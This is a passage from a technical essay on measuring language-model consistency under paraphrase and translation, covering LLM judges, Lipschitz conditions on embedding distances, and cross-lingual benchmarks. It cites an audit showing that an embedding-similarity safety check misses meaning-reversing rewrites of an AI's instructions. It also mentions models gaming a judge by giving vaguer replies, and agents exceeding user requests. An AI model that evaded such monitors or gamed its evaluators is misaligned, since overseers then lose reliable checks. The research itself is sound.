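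A judge's verdict can also depend on the wording of its instructions. *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge* tested five models on several kinds of grading task, each with an original prompt and four rewordings. Agreement between repeated runs of the same prompt, measured by kappa, was 0.89. Human annotators working from the different wordings reached 0.80. The models' average agreement across wordings was much lower, though the paper gives it as 0.24 in one place and 0.40 in another.

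One task, in which the model rates from 1 to 5 how closely the content of one text matches that of another, is close to judging sameness of meaning. Agreement across wordings ranged from 0.23 to 0.54 across the five models and averaged 0.39. The measure counts a 4 and a 5 as complete disagreement, so a yes-or-no version of the task might look more stable. None of the five models is among the strongest of late 2026.

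The experiment is open to the same objection, because somebody had to decide that the prompts were equivalent. Claude 3 Opus wrote them, and the researchers checked them using human annotators, three other language models and embeddings. The annotators' average rating for how closely two prompts matched in the task they described was 76 out of 100. In one pair, the original asks whether a response is "understandable" and the rewording asks whether it is "clear and easy to comprehend". A clumsy reply can be understandable without being easy to comprehend, so a judge that answers yes to one prompt and no to the other may be following both correctly.

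Using a panel of judges helps less than it seems to, because models tend to make the same mistakes. If three judges each erred independently on 10% of pairs, a majority vote would err on only 2.8%. Chejarla measured how often errors coincide for eight models answering questions rather than judging sameness. On school mathematics problems, the models were wrong 5.4% of the time on average. When one model was wrong, a similar-sized model from another company gave the same wrong answer 32% of the time. Asking the same model again, with random sampling, reproduced the wrong answer 46% of the time. A judge from another family is therefore a better check than asking the same model again, but its agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the models' errors were independent.

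### When an imperfect judge is good enough

Defining sameness of meaning by the judge's verdict doesn't stop the regress. Suppose a tester counts two questions as paraphrases whenever a certain model, given a certain prompt, accepts them. The judge then can't be wrong. But rewording its prompt gives a different set of paraphrases, and the tester can justify choosing one set over the other only by appealing to another opinion about meaning.

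If the judge is instead a quick way to estimate what competent readers would say, the tester can check it by asking some of them, and needs no further standard. Grice and Strawson appealed to this kind of agreement among people when they defended synonymy. The readers don't need to be unanimous, but their disagreement limits how precisely anyone can calibrate the judge.

Suppose that hand labels show the judge calling 5% of matching answers different and 8% of different answers the same. If v is the true share of answers that change and m is the measured share, then:

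m = 0.92v + 0.05(1 − v), so v = (m − 0.05) / 0.87

A measured rate of 12% gives a true rate of about 8%. If the 5% figure is uncertain by two points either way, which takes about 450 labelled matching pairs, the true rate lies between about 6% and 10%. That is accurate enough for many purposes. But for a more stable model with a measured rate of 6%, the same uncertainty allows any true rate from 0% to 3.4%, which can make the same judge useless.

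Comparing two models is easier in principle, because the false differences cancel. If their measured rates are 12% and 9%, the true gap is 3 / 0.87, or about 3.4 points, even if the 5% figure is slightly off. This works only if the judge makes the same errors on both models' answers, and the results for long and short answers suggest that it often won't. For example, two models might each change 5% of their answers, but one always replies briefly and the other varies in length. If the judge wrongly marks 5% of the first model's matching answers as different, and 12% of the second's, their measured rates would be about 9% and 16%, although they are equally stable. The tester should label a sample of each model's answers, and also check the judge separately on any kind of rewording that gets its own figure.

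Calibration stops working when someone optimises against the judge. The last section described this for searches, which find the changes of meaning that a filter misses. The same could happen when a model is trained to give answers that a judge accepts as consistent. The model might learn to give shorter or vaguer replies, which the judge would match more easily, and the error rates measured before training would no longer apply. Labelling new replies by hand after training would reveal the change, provided that the labellers also check whether the replies still answer the question.

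## Can invariance be made a matter of degree with embedding distances?

A judge has to answer yes or no even for pairs of texts that divide human readers. A tester can avoid that verdict by measuring how far apart two texts are and allowing the outputs to differ more as the distance grows. The requirement then becomes:

For all inputs x and x′: D(f(x), f(x′)) ≤ L × d(x, x′).

Here d is a distance between inputs, D is a distance between outputs, and L is a fixed number. This is a Lipschitz condition, and the smallest L that satisfies it is the Lipschitz constant of f. If L is 2 and two questions are 0.1 apart, the outputs may be at most 0.2 apart. Applying the condition requires choosing d, but not deciding whether the questions are paraphrases.

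### A condition from research on fairness

Dwork, Hardt and colleagues (2011), in *Fairness Through Awareness*, used this condition to express the idea that similar people should receive similar treatment. They considered classifiers that give each person a probability distribution over outcomes, such as which credit card advertisement a visitor to a website sees. The distributions for two people may differ by no more than the distance between those people. (They leave out L, which amounts to building it into d.)

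Total variation, one of their measures of the difference between distributions, runs from 0 to 1. With only two possible outcomes, it is the difference between the probabilities that the two distributions assign to either outcome. The two wordings in the earlier example yield Showtime with probabilities 0.9 and 0.6, so the total variation is 0.3.

For Dwork and colleagues, d should capture how similar two people are for the task at hand. They don't provide a general formula for it, and they expect a regulator or a civil rights organisation to propose the distance and the public to debate it. They describe justifying access to such a distance as one of the most challenging parts of their framework. *Individual Fairness via Local Predictive Consistency* (2026) calls the need for a meaningful comparison structure a recurring challenge.

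A classifier that gives everyone the same distribution satisfies the condition for any d, just as a constant model satisfies exact invariance. Dwork and colleagues therefore look for the classifier with the lowest expected loss among those that satisfy the condition.

### What the graded form gains

Suppose first that D has only two values, 0 for the same answer and 1 for different answers. If two inputs are closer than 1/L, then L × d is below 1, so D must be 0 and the answers must match. "Closer than 1/L" is a tolerance relation, so, as before, all texts in a chain must get the same answer if each is closer than 1/L to the next.

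Using probabilities avoids this. Suppose a model is asked whether every delegate backed the motion, and it answers yes with probability 0.95 for the "all" report and 0.05 for the "some" report. The total variation is 0.9, so with L = 5 the two reports must be at least 0.18 apart. If they are exactly 0.18 apart and a third report lies halfway between them, its probability of yes must be within 0.45 of both, so it must be 0.5. The condition therefore allows the answer to change from yes to no, but the model must be unsure about reports close to where the change happens.

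That uncertainty is reasonable for a vague question, such as whether the motion had broad support, but it is a fault when the question has a sharp boundary. Suppose one report says that 49 delegates backed the motion, another says 50, and the user asks whether at least 50 did. If the reports' embeddings are 0.01 apart and L is 5, the model's probability of answering yes can differ by at most 0.05 between them. The model must either be close to guessing on both reports or be confidently wrong about one of them.

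The guarantee also depends on how the model picks its answer. Dwork and colleagues show that if the model samples its answer, the guarantee still holds after any further processing, so a tester can group "Showtime" with "It was Showtime". The guarantee doesn't hold under deterministic decoding, where the printed answer can still switch abruptly.

### How an encoder turns texts into distances

To apply the condition to language, researchers usually calculate d from embeddings. Developers train most sentence encoders contrastively, using pairs of texts that belong together, such as a question and its answer. They adjust the encoder so that paired texts get similar vectors and unrelated texts get dissimilar ones. Each training step for *Neurograf v1* (2026), a family of Romanian models, compared a true pair with 47 alternatives from the same batch.

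An encoder can often pick the right text out of 48 by topic or vocabulary alone. *Neurograf v1* acknowledges that many of its true pairs share a lot of words, which the model can use to match them. Contrastive training teaches an encoder to separate a sentence from its negation only if the texts it must reject include negations. *Choosing a Text Embedding Model* (2026) explains that the kind of similarity an encoder learns depends on the task it was trained on.

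To compare two vectors u and v, one multiplies their matching entries, adds up the products, and divides by the product of the vectors' lengths:

cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (‖u‖ × ‖v‖)

For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products of matching entries add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the cosine is 24/25, or 0.96. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine, here 0.04. Real embeddings have hundreds or thousands of entries, but the calculation is the same.

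Cosine distance is awkward to use in a Lipschitz condition because two short steps can add up to less than the direct distance. Vectors 15 degrees apart have a cosine distance of 0.034, and vectors 30 degrees apart have one of 0.134. With L = 5, the condition applied directly to two texts 30 degrees apart lets their outputs differ by up to 0.67. If a third text lies halfway between them, applying the condition to each step limits the difference to 0.17 per step, or 0.34 in total.

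Adding more intermediate texts tightens the limit further. Across a right angle, 90 steps of one degree have a total cosine distance of about 0.014, so with L = 5 the outputs at the two ends can differ by at most 0.07. With enough texts in between, the condition again forces nearly the same output everywhere, even when the outputs are probabilities. Dwork and colleagues allow such distances, since they don't strictly require the direct distance to be at most the sum of the steps. A tester can avoid the problem by using the angle itself, or the straight-line distance between vectors scaled to length 1.

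### When the bound permits everything

A more serious problem arises when texts that need different answers are closer together than true paraphrases. Suppose, for illustration, that a sentence and its negation are 0.02 apart, and that the correct answer to a question is yes for one and no for the other. A model that is certain and right in both cases has outputs 1 apart, so L must be at least 1/0.02 = 50. For a true paraphrase at a distance of 0.15, the condition then allows the output to differ by 50 × 0.15 = 7.5. Since outputs can differ by at most 1, the model could answer yes for the original and no for the paraphrase and still satisfy the condition.

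Switching to straight-line distance doesn't help enough. The negation is then 0.2 away and the paraphrase about 0.55 away, so L must be at least 5, and even L = 5 allows the paraphrase's output to differ by up to about 2.7.

If a model answers correctly with full confidence, a Lipschitz condition limits how much its output can change on a paraphrase only when the paraphrase is closer to the original than any two texts that need opposite answers are to each other. To keep the change below 0.1, the paraphrase must be ten times closer than the closest such pair. A tester can lower the Lipschitz constant L by accepting less confident answers, but a model that assigns 0.9 to each right answer still needs an L of 40 in this example.

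### Measured distances

Cao (2025), in *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings*, compared "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" with a close paraphrase, "Polar bear study may boost fight against obesity", and with its negation. Eight of nine encoders placed the negation closer to the original than the paraphrase, and the ninth placed both at the same distance. The table converts some of Cao's similarity scores into distances and applies the calculation above.

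| Encoder | Distance to paraphrase | Distance to negation | Smallest possible L | Change then allowed on paraphrase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gte-base-en-v1.5 | 0.18 | 0.06 | 17 | 3.0 |
| bge-base-en-v1.5 | 0.12 | 0.04 | 25 | 3.0 |
| e5-large-v2 | 0.07 | 0.04 | 25 | 1.8 |
| mxbai-embed-large-v1 | 0.11 | 0.07 | 14 | 1.6 |
| multilingual-e5 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 20 | 1.0 |

None of these limits rules anything out. The example is worse than average, though. Across the sentence pairs that people rated most similar, the encoders placed the paraphrase closer than the negation 77% of the time. But a Lipschitz condition must hold for every pair, so the other 23% are enough to raise L.

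Distances as small as the illustrative 0.02 do occur. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports a similarity of 0.96 after changing "may be available" to "may very well be available" in a long sentence about grants for Fulbright scholars. Negating one of the sentences produced a similarity of 0.98, a distance of 0.02. A single changed word tends to affect the distance less in a longer text, so distance is likely to be less useful for detecting changes in meaning in prompts that contain whole documents.

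Changed numbers cause similar trouble. *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (Opitz and Michail, 2026) tested 24 encoders on measurements, where physics gives the right distances. Both of the encoders it examined most closely placed "2.5 meters" closer to "7.5 meters" than to "3 meters", apparently because of the shared decimal. Given a measurement and two others, the encoders identified the nearer one 68% of the time on average, and the best encoder did so 75% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Exact equivalents in different units could also be far apart. The best match between units, for seconds and milliseconds in one encoder, had a similarity of only about 0.9.

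Deng, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing the Numeracy Gap*, found much the same in sentences about finance. For a question such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", an encoder had to place a sentence about an investor with a 20% stake closer to the question than one about an investor with a 5% stake. Thirteen encoders averaged 54% accuracy, barely better than guessing.

In *Sentence Smith*, Li, Michail and colleagues (2025) used a program that converts a sentence into a graph of who does what to whom, edits the graph and turns it back into text. It can swap roles, for example by changing "The snake bites the tiger" into "The tiger bites the snake". Across 29 encoders, 21% of sentences with swapped roles were at least as close to the original as a true paraphrase was. The figure was 29% for negation and 31% for replacing a word with its opposite.

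*ALEE* (Michail, Psychias and colleagues, 2026) later tested whether 14 encoders place a translation closer to the original English sentence than to an altered version of it. The two English versions share most of their words, so word overlap favors the wrong one much less than it does when the correct answer is a freely worded paraphrase. Even so, no encoder got every case right. Negation was the easiest change to detect, and accuracy was about 15% lower for paragraphs than for single sentences.

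### Shared words or shared meaning

These results fit an earlier conclusion by Peng, Weir and Weeds (2023), in *Testing Paraphrase Models on Recognising Sentence Pairs*, that the amount of shared wording dominates the similarity scores of the encoders they tested. They took a sentence, an exact paraphrase of it, and three versions with one, two or three pairs of words swapped. The encoder SimCSE ranked the exact paraphrase first in 71% of 63 such groups from Quora questions. After the researchers translated the paraphrases into German and back, which reduced their word overlap with the originals from 95% to 60%, SimCSE ranked them first in only 32% of groups, where guessing would give 25%. The rate for an encoder trained specifically on paraphrases fell from 67% to 5%.

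A recent audit supports this for pairs as people normally write them, but not as a general limit on encoders. *Similarity Gates Approve Reversals* (Frias, 2026) examined a safety check meant to stop an AI system from changing the meaning of its instructions. The check raised an alarm if a rewrite's cosine distance from the original was more than 0.4. None of 56 rewrites that broke the meaning set it off, including one that changed "Withhold the study drug" to "Administer the study drug" for patients with chest tightness, at a distance of 0.039. Distances ranged from 0.0003 to 0.168 for the meaning-breaking rewrites and from 0.007 to 0.131 for 15 faithful ones.

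People usually reverse an instruction by changing a word or two, but they often paraphrase it by changing most of the words. Frias therefore built a second set of pairs in which reversals and paraphrases shared the same number of words with the original. In this set, reversals moved the embedding further than paraphrases in 29 of 36 comparisons. On pairs with high overlap, the two best encoder setups had AUCs between 0.79 and 0.90 for distinguishing a reversal from a paraphrase. The sets had only ten pairs of each kind per task, and only one annotator labelled them.

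So encoders do register some reversals, and some do so fairly well. That doesn't fix the Lipschitz condition, because the pairs it covers can differ in word overlap. It has to allow for both one-word reversals, whose embeddings are very close, and free paraphrases, whose embeddings are much further apart. If the closest meaning-breaking pair in Frias's audit needs opposite answers, L has to be roughly 3,000.

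One might instead measure d by counting edits. *Principles of Lipschitz continuity in neural networks* (2026) describes classifiers that satisfy a Lipschitz condition for Levenshtein distance, the number of characters one must insert, delete or replace to turn one text into another. This distance is well-behaved and suits typing errors, but it shows the same fault more clearly when used for meaning. Inserting "not", which can reverse a sentence's meaning, takes four edits (including a space), while replacing "heart attack" with its synonym "myocardial infarction" takes many more.

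### Estimating L from pairs

To estimate L for a model, a tester samples pairs of inputs, divides each pair's output distance by its input distance, and takes the largest ratio. If three pairs give 0.05/0.10 = 0.5, 0.30/0.30 = 1 and 0.20/0.04 = 5, the estimate is 5. This is a lower bound on L, because an untested pair may have a larger ratio. *Fitting Is Not Enough* (2026) also obtains a lower bound by sampling, and notes that the simplest upper bound, the product of the layers' constants, is very loose.

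The gap between the sampled maximum and the true constant can be large. If one pair in 10,000 has a very high ratio, a tester who samples 1,000 pairs has about a 90% chance of missing all of them. Most random pairs are also far apart, which keeps their ratios low, whereas the highest ratios come from close pairs with different outputs. A tester should therefore deliberately include pairs that differ by a negation or a number, although a high ratio on those pairs may only mean that the model was right to answer them differently.

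*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the average ratio as well as the maximum, because the average reflects typical behaviour. The average is useful, but it doesn't bound the ratio for any particular pair. *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* (2018) notes that no method based on sampling can guarantee Dwork's condition for every pair.

Reporting that a model has some finite L also tells readers very little. As *On the use of graph models to achieve individual and group fairness* (2026) notes, any model has an effective Lipschitz constant on a finite dataset, which is the largest ratio of output distance to input distance among its pairs. The only exception is when two inputs at distance 0 get different outputs. A claim about L is informative only if the tester fixes a value in advance, so that a single pair with a higher ratio would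 refute it.

### Lipschitz-style measures for language models

Several recent papers assume a Lipschitz condition or test it on something other than rewordings. *Bounds of Chain-of-Thought Robustness* (2025) assumes that each reasoning step multiplies an error in the model's internal state by at most γ and adds at most C times the change in the input. Under this assumption, if γ is below 1, the initial error fades as the model reasons for longer, but the bound on the total error approaches C/(1 − γ) times the change in the input rather than zero. With γ = 0.9 and C = 0.5, that limit is five times the change.

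*Entropy-informed Decoding* (2026) supports its assumption with measurements on 100 prompts. The researchers added small random changes to the prompts' embeddings and compared the change in the expected value of the continuation with the change in next-token probabilities. The ratio was about 1.5 at the 95th percentile. That figure leaves out the largest 5% of ratios, and random noise in an embedding needn't resemble any rewording. Both quantities also describe the model's output, so their ratio doesn't show how much the output changes when a user rephrases a question.

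*Proof-Carrying Certificates for LLM Pipelines* (2026) comes closer to what the vacuity calculation requires. For a given text, it uses one list of edits that preserve the meaning and another of edits that change it. It then compares the largest shift in the embedding from the first list with the smallest shift from the second, and the text passes if the second is larger. The polar bear sentence would fail this test with all nine of Cao's encoders. The paper states openly that the certificate depends on the lists being right, which mathematics can't establish, and asks whoever uses it to keep checking them against evidence such as human labels. (A later section covers proofs about whole regions of embedding space.)

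*Hallucination-R1*, the study that trained a paraphraser to cause wrong answers, measures the normalised embedding distance between the original and reworded questions, then measures it again with the model's answer included with each question. Including the answers usually increased the distance for rewordings that caused a failure, and usually didn't for the others. Some of this is expected, since different answers add different words to the two texts.

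### Embeddings on the output side

Embeddings can also supply D, the distance between outputs, which is convenient for long replies. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) used them to measure how much replies to open-ended requests vary. The researchers collected 50 replies from each of 25 models to each of 100 requests, such as "Write a metaphor about time". In 79% of cases, one model's replies to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8. Between different models, average similarity ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Randomly paired replies to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2, but the researchers present this only as a guide to the scale, since replies to the same request naturally share a topic.

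Jiang and colleagues also paraphrased the requests and found that the replies still shared phrases word for word. A test of paraphrase invariance would score this as good behaviour, but they consider it a fault, because a request for a metaphor has many good answers and they want models to offer more of them. A low D therefore doesn't show that a model is behaving well unless the task calls for one answer.

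Embedding distances can hide a contradiction between answers. Suppose two wordings of a clinical question are 0.10 apart, and the model answers "withhold the study drug" to one and "administer the study drug" to the other. If those answers are 0.039 apart, as in Frias's example, the output distance D is 0.39 times the input distance. The model then satisfies the condition that D be at most L times the input distance, with L = 1, while giving opposite instructions. Computing D from the probabilities of "withhold" and "administer" would reveal the conflict.

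### A distance made for the task

Dwork and colleagues would presumably answer that a general-purpose encoder is the wrong source for d. Cao moves towards a task-specific distance by giving more weight to the parts of the embedding that best separate negations from paraphrases, and using these weights only where negation matters. This improved the detection of negation, but a distance tuned on one set of texts may not suit another. Frias tuned a version of the safety check that takes word overlap into account, then tested it on two other sets of texts. Guessing would give a balanced accuracy of 50%. The check reached 75% on one set but 53% on the other, which came from a separate writing session.

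For a narrow task, people can define d directly. If the user asks what share of delegates backed a motion, the distance between two reports could be the difference between the shares they state. "30%" and "three in ten" are at distance 0 and must get the same output, while "30%" and "40%" are 0.1 apart. With L = 1, a correct model satisfies the condition exactly, and the limit is tight enough to catch an unstable one. But calculating this distance requires working out the right answer for each report, which removes the main advantage of metamorphic testing.

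Most tasks fall between these cases, and for them the tester's freedom to choose d needs some limit. According to lecture slides from Duke University, any classifier is fair in Dwork's sense under some distance, and a good distance may be harder to learn than a good classifier. A tester who picks the encoder after seeing the model's answers can therefore make almost any model look stable.

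## Can translation serve as the equivalence relation?

A tester who uses translations to choose pairs has less freedom than one who picks an encoder. Professional translators work to a standard that is older than language models, and anyone who reads both languages can check the result. Many benchmarks already exist in several languages, so the pairs are ready to use. Requiring the same answer across languages, which researchers call cross-lingual consistency, also seems reasonable. *Cross-Lingual Consistency of Factual Knowledge in Multilingual Language Models* (Qi, Fernández and Bisazza, 2023) argues that a model that knows Beijing is the capital of China should give the same answer when asked in another language.

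### Translating the answers too

In the template, R(x, x′) now means that x′ is a translation of x. The output relation S must also change to hold between answers that are translations of each other, because a model that answers "Vienna" in English and "Wien" in German has given the same answer. The test then depends on translation for both inputs and outputs, and a mistake in either can look like a fault in the model.

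Liu, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Language Models for Crosslingual Consistency*, state the requirement for a model that samples its answers. With English and German, an English prompt goes through three steps:

1. Translate the prompt into German.
2. Sample the model's answer to the German prompt.
3. Translate that answer into English.

These steps produce a distribution over English answers. The model is consistent if this distribution is close enough to the one it gives when answering the English prompt directly, and if the same holds starting from German. Because translation adds randomness, Liu and colleagues let the tester sharpen or flatten the translated distribution before comparing, which makes the definition lenient. Suppose the model answers Showtime 90% of the time and HBO 10% in English, but 60% and 40% in German. Sharpening can turn 60 and 40 into 90 and 10, so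 the model counts as perfectly consistent, although German users get the wrong network, HBO, four times as often.

The paper also proves that a model which fully optimises its training objective is exactly consistent. The proof assumes that the translators are invertible, meaning that translating a text out and back always restores the original text. Then no two English questions could share a German translation. But a human translator might well use the same German sentence for both "Which network originally aired Homeland?" and "What network first broadcast Homeland?"

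### Comparing rankings with RankC

One simple measure of consistency between two languages is the share of questions a model answers correctly in both, out of those it answers correctly in at least one. This leaves out shared mistakes, although giving the same wrong answer in both languages is also consistent. Qi, Fernández and Bisazza found that BLOOM-3b, a small multilingual model, sometimes gave the same wrong answer in English, Spanish and Vietnamese. Their measure, RankC, counts such agreement towards consistency.

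RankC needs a list of N candidate answers to each question, which the model ranks by probability in each language. For each j from 1 to N, P@j is the share of the top j candidates that the two languages have in common. The score for a question is the weighted average of these shares, with the following weights:

w_j = e^(N−j) / (e^(N−1) + e^(N−2) + … + e^0)

For three candidates, the weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Suppose the model's English ranking for the Homeland question is Showtime, HBO, AMC. The table gives the score for four possible Spanish rankings.

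| Spanish ranking | P@1 | P@2 | P@3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showtime, HBO, AMC | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Showtime, AMC, HBO | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.88 |
| HBO, Showtime, AMC | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 |
| AMC, HBO, Showtime | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.21 |

RankC for a pair of languages is the average of the per-question scores. The formula doesn't take into account which answer is correct, and it puts most of the weight on first place in the rankings. The score can't reach 0, because both lists contain the same candidates. Two unrelated rankings score about 0.16 on average with ten candidates and 0.38 with four, so scores from tests with different numbers of options aren't comparable.

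### Results from 2023 to 2025

In 2023, BLOOM-3b's average RankC across 17 languages was 25%, not far above the roughly 16% expected from unrelated rankings. The model's rankings tended to agree more between languages written in the Latin alphabet, including unrelated ones such as Vietnamese and Spanish. They also agreed well between Russian and Ukrainian, which are closely related and share an alphabet. Making the model five times larger raised the average by only about two percentage points.

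Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Cross-Lingual Consistency Enhancement Methods in Multilingual Language Models*, report scores between 35% and 42% for three newer small models on questions from the same dataset. They paired each language only with English, not with every other language, which may account for some of the increase. The same models scored 65% to 67% on a multiple-choice test, but that test had only four options.

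A model might give the same answer in different languages simply because it learned the fact separately in each. *ECLeKTic* (Goldman, Shaham and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses facts that a model probably learned in only one language. They come from articles that existed in only one of 12 language editions of Wikipedia, such as the German article on Tobias Meister, who usually dubs Brad Pitt. Gemini wrote questions from the articles, and a machine translated them into the other 11 languages. Human annotators checked both steps, adding details that foreign readers would need, such as "the Israeli adaption" for a question about the television series Survivor. They discarded questions that wouldn't translate, which left 384.

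Gemini 2.0 Pro, the best model overall, answered correctly in both the original language and the other language in just over 41% of cases. When it answered correctly in the original language, it also did so in another language 65% of the time. This rate, called the transfer score, ranged from 23.5% for Portuguese questions translated into Japanese to 100% for German questions translated into Indonesian, an unrelated language that uses the same alphabet. However, there were only 16 German questions. Direction also mattered, since the average score was 79% from Hindi into other languages and 60% from other languages into Hindi.

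### Is the gap closing?

Bajpai, Briakou and colleagues (2026), in *Are Multilingual Models Improving?*, tested 20 models, including Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.7. They point out that the transfer score can rise just because a model becomes more reliable in the original language. Their alternative score compares how often a model answers the same question correctly in each language over ten attempts. If this score is 0.85, a model that answers a question correctly eight times in ten in the original language should answer it correctly about 6.8 times in ten in another language.

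On school mathematics, the median score rose from 0.90 for older models to 0.97 for newer ones, and on academic multiple-choice questions from 0.75 to 0.93. Bajpai and colleagues call both tests nearly solved but say that progress on ECLeKTic has stalled. The finding of a stall depends on how they grouped the models. Their main method could move a newer model into the older group if that improved the statistical fit. When they divided the models strictly by date, the median on ECLeKTic rose from 0.65 to 0.75, and the confidence intervals didn't overlap. Recall of facts therefore seems to be improving, but scores are still lower than on the other two tests. Gemini 3 Flash scored 0.85 and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.74.

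Script still mattered for recalling facts. On ECLeKTic, the average score was 0.79 between languages with the same script and 0.62 between languages with different ones, while script made almost no difference on the other two tests. To recall a fact, a model may have to recognise a name it has mostly seen in another script, which arithmetic doesn't require. Reasoning can also vary by language. *XLGoBench* (2026) builds puzzles from templates that people have checked, and models still did worse in some languages, especially Tamil and Telugu.

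The gaps are larger when a task takes many steps. *OmnilingualGAIA2* (Caciolai, Huguet Cabot and colleagues, 2026) tested seven AI agents on tasks such as managing email and calendars, in English and ten other languages. With three attempts per task, every agent did worse outside English, by 8.8 to 18.4 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.7 fell from 82.7% to 73.6%.

Caciolai and colleagues also conclude that the gap doesn't close as models grow, because it widened from 8.1 to 12.7 points between the smallest and largest Qwen 3.5 models they tested. But the largest model did much better in English, and scores in the other languages rose from about 55% to 60% of the English score. None of these studies covers the strongest models of late 2026.

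### Missing knowledge and unreached knowledge

If a model answers a question correctly in Hindi but incorrectly in Hebrew, it has evidently learned something that it fails to use in Hebrew. If it fails in both languages, it may never have learned the fact. *INCLUDE-2.0* (Romanou, Grandury et al., 2026) separates these cases using exam questions from 86 countries, each in its original language and in an English translation by GPT-5.5. It treats questions that a model gets wrong in both versions as probable gaps in the model's knowledge.

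A correct answer in only one language may be a guess. The questions have four options, so a model guessing independently in both languages has a 37.5% chance of being right in exactly one. Average scores are better evidence. On local knowledge such as traditional instruments and regional food, Gemini 3.5 Flash scored 75.2% in the original languages and 63.3% in English. This suggests that the model stores many facts it can't retrieve when asked in English. But it also scored 5.6 points lower in English on subjects such as mathematics and physics, where local knowledge shouldn't matter, so translation errors may explain part of the gap on local knowledge.

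Hints provide more direct evidence that a model can have facts it fails to retrieve. When Goldman and colleagues told Gemini 2.0 Flash which language a fact came from, its transfer score rose from 62% to 70%. Adding the title of the original article raised it to 76%. The hints didn't state the answers, so the model must have already had at least some of the facts it failed to give without them.

Diskind, Trainin and colleagues (2026), in *Cross-Lingual Exploration for Parametric Knowledge*, had six models work through questions in different languages. On questions about facts that Wikipedia covers in every tested language, reasoning in the question's language raised accuracy by 7 points. Having the model consider where the fact came from and pick a language to reason in raised accuracy by 16 points, with about the same amount of compute. On ECLeKTic, the gains were 6 and 15 points. Always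 reasoning in English raised accuracy by 12 points on the Wikipedia questions and 9 points on ECLeKTic.

Studies of models' internal processing suggest where some of these failures occur. *Lost in Multilinguality* (2025) describes a model that identified Ottawa as Canada's capital in its middle layers but then output the Chinese name for Toronto. In *Paths Not Taken*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) also found that models retrieve facts through English-centred steps and translate them in later layers. Weaker comprehension in other languages also contributes. In *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap* (2026), five models answered questions about content the researchers supplied, and all five still did better in English.

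*Rethinking Cross-Lingual Gaps via Response Variance* (Piratla, Jain and colleagues, 2025) suggests instead that models know the same answer in both languages but are less sure of it in one. One test question is when Kreeda Bharti, an Indian organisation, was established (1992). A model that couldn't reach the fact in Hebrew should guess almost any year, but Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers clustered around 1992. When the researchers combined ten answers per language, the differences between languages shrank. They estimate that their explanation fits about 90% of ECLeKTic questions and 95% of those in a multiple-choice test. The first estimate relies on averaged embeddings, which can hide disagreements, but the second compares the options the models chose.

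At temperature 0, Gemini answered the Kreeda Bharti question with 1986 every time. At the default temperature, its answers averaged 1991.7, with a standard deviation of 8.4 years. A tester who uses deterministic decoding could mistake such uncertainty for confidence in the wrong year.

### When the translation is wrong

Even professional translators make mistakes that change the right answer to a question. In *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025) re-examined a popular set of 250 school mathematics problems that professionals had translated into ten languages. One German translation dropped the "not" from a question about how many girls were not in the girl scouts. Another changed the cost of an orange from "5 less" than a watermelon to "5 times less".

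On the original data, GPT-5 scored 17.6 points lower in French than in English. About 10 of those points came from the program that read the answers, which didn't recognise "2.000" as the French way of writing 2,000. After the researchers fixed the program and corrected the questions, the gap was 1.2 points, or three questions. They may have overcorrected slightly, because they looked for faults where most of the strong models had failed, then retranslated or reworded the question until models could solve it. This could also remove questions that were hard for other reasons.

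Machine translation allows larger tests but adds errors. Caciolai and colleagues attribute 55% of Claude Opus 4.7's gap to the model, 35% to translation defects and 10% to faulty grading. One English task mentioned calendar events "whose titles begin with 'Research'". The Spanish, Mandarin and Japanese versions translated "titles" as job titles, and the agent failed all three attempts in each language.

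A translation can preserve the facts and still change how the writer comes across. In *Language Invariant Properties in Natural Language Processing*, Bianchi, Nozza and Hovy (2022) used classifiers to predict reviewers' gender from customer reviews before and after translation. For Italian reviews, the share classified as written by men rose from 53–56% to 64% after translation into English. German reviews showed a similar shift. Sentiment was largely preserved when they translated Spanish tweets into English. The study tested classifiers' predictions rather than readers' impressions, but a model that adapts its replies to the user could respond to the same cues.

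### Distinctions that grammar requires

Translation can change a sentence's meaning even when the translator makes no mistake. An English speaker can mention "the doctor" without indicating a gender, while a Spanish speaker normally has to choose between "el doctor" and "la doctora". French requires a choice between a familiar and a polite "you". In Turkish, "Ahmet geldi" and "Ahmet gelmiş" both mean that Ahmet came, but the second indicates that the speaker inferred it or heard it from someone else. A translator therefore has to add information to some sentences and drop it from others.

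Information dropped in translation can affect what a model does. In the agent tests, three linguists found that Mandarin, Japanese and Indonesian versions of a task often lacked the cues that English gives through articles and plural endings. The missing cues led to some of the most serious cases of agents doing more than the user had asked.

Translating out and back can also connect two sentences with different meanings. Turkish uses one pronoun, "o", for both "he" and "she", so "O bir doktor" correctly translates both "She is a doctor" and "He is a doctor". Suppose a prompt contains one of these three sentences and asks whether the doctor is a woman. The right answer is yes for the "she" prompt and no for the "he" prompt, and the Turkish prompt doesn't contain enough information to answer. Exact invariance requires the same answer to all three. Church's reply to Mates relied on the same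 effect, using two English sentences that shared one German translation.

"Is a correct translation of" is therefore not an equivalence relation, since chains of correct translations can link texts that need different answers. But a finished parallel test set can define one. ECLeKTic sorts its 4,608 texts into 384 groups of 12, with one text per language in each group. If no text appears in two groups, the groups form a fixed partition, and the invariance requirement applies only within each group. The annotators' added details help ensure that all 12 texts in a group have the same right answer. However, the specification covers only those texts, so a question in a Turkish user's own words belongs to no group.

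### Quine on translation

Quine, who had questioned synonymy within a language, thought translation had the same problem. In *Word and Object* (1960), he imagined a linguist studying an unknown language whose speakers say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word could mean "rabbit" or "undetached part of a rabbit", since both are present on the same occasions. Quine argued that linguists could write two conflicting translation manuals that each fit everything the speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make one of them correct.

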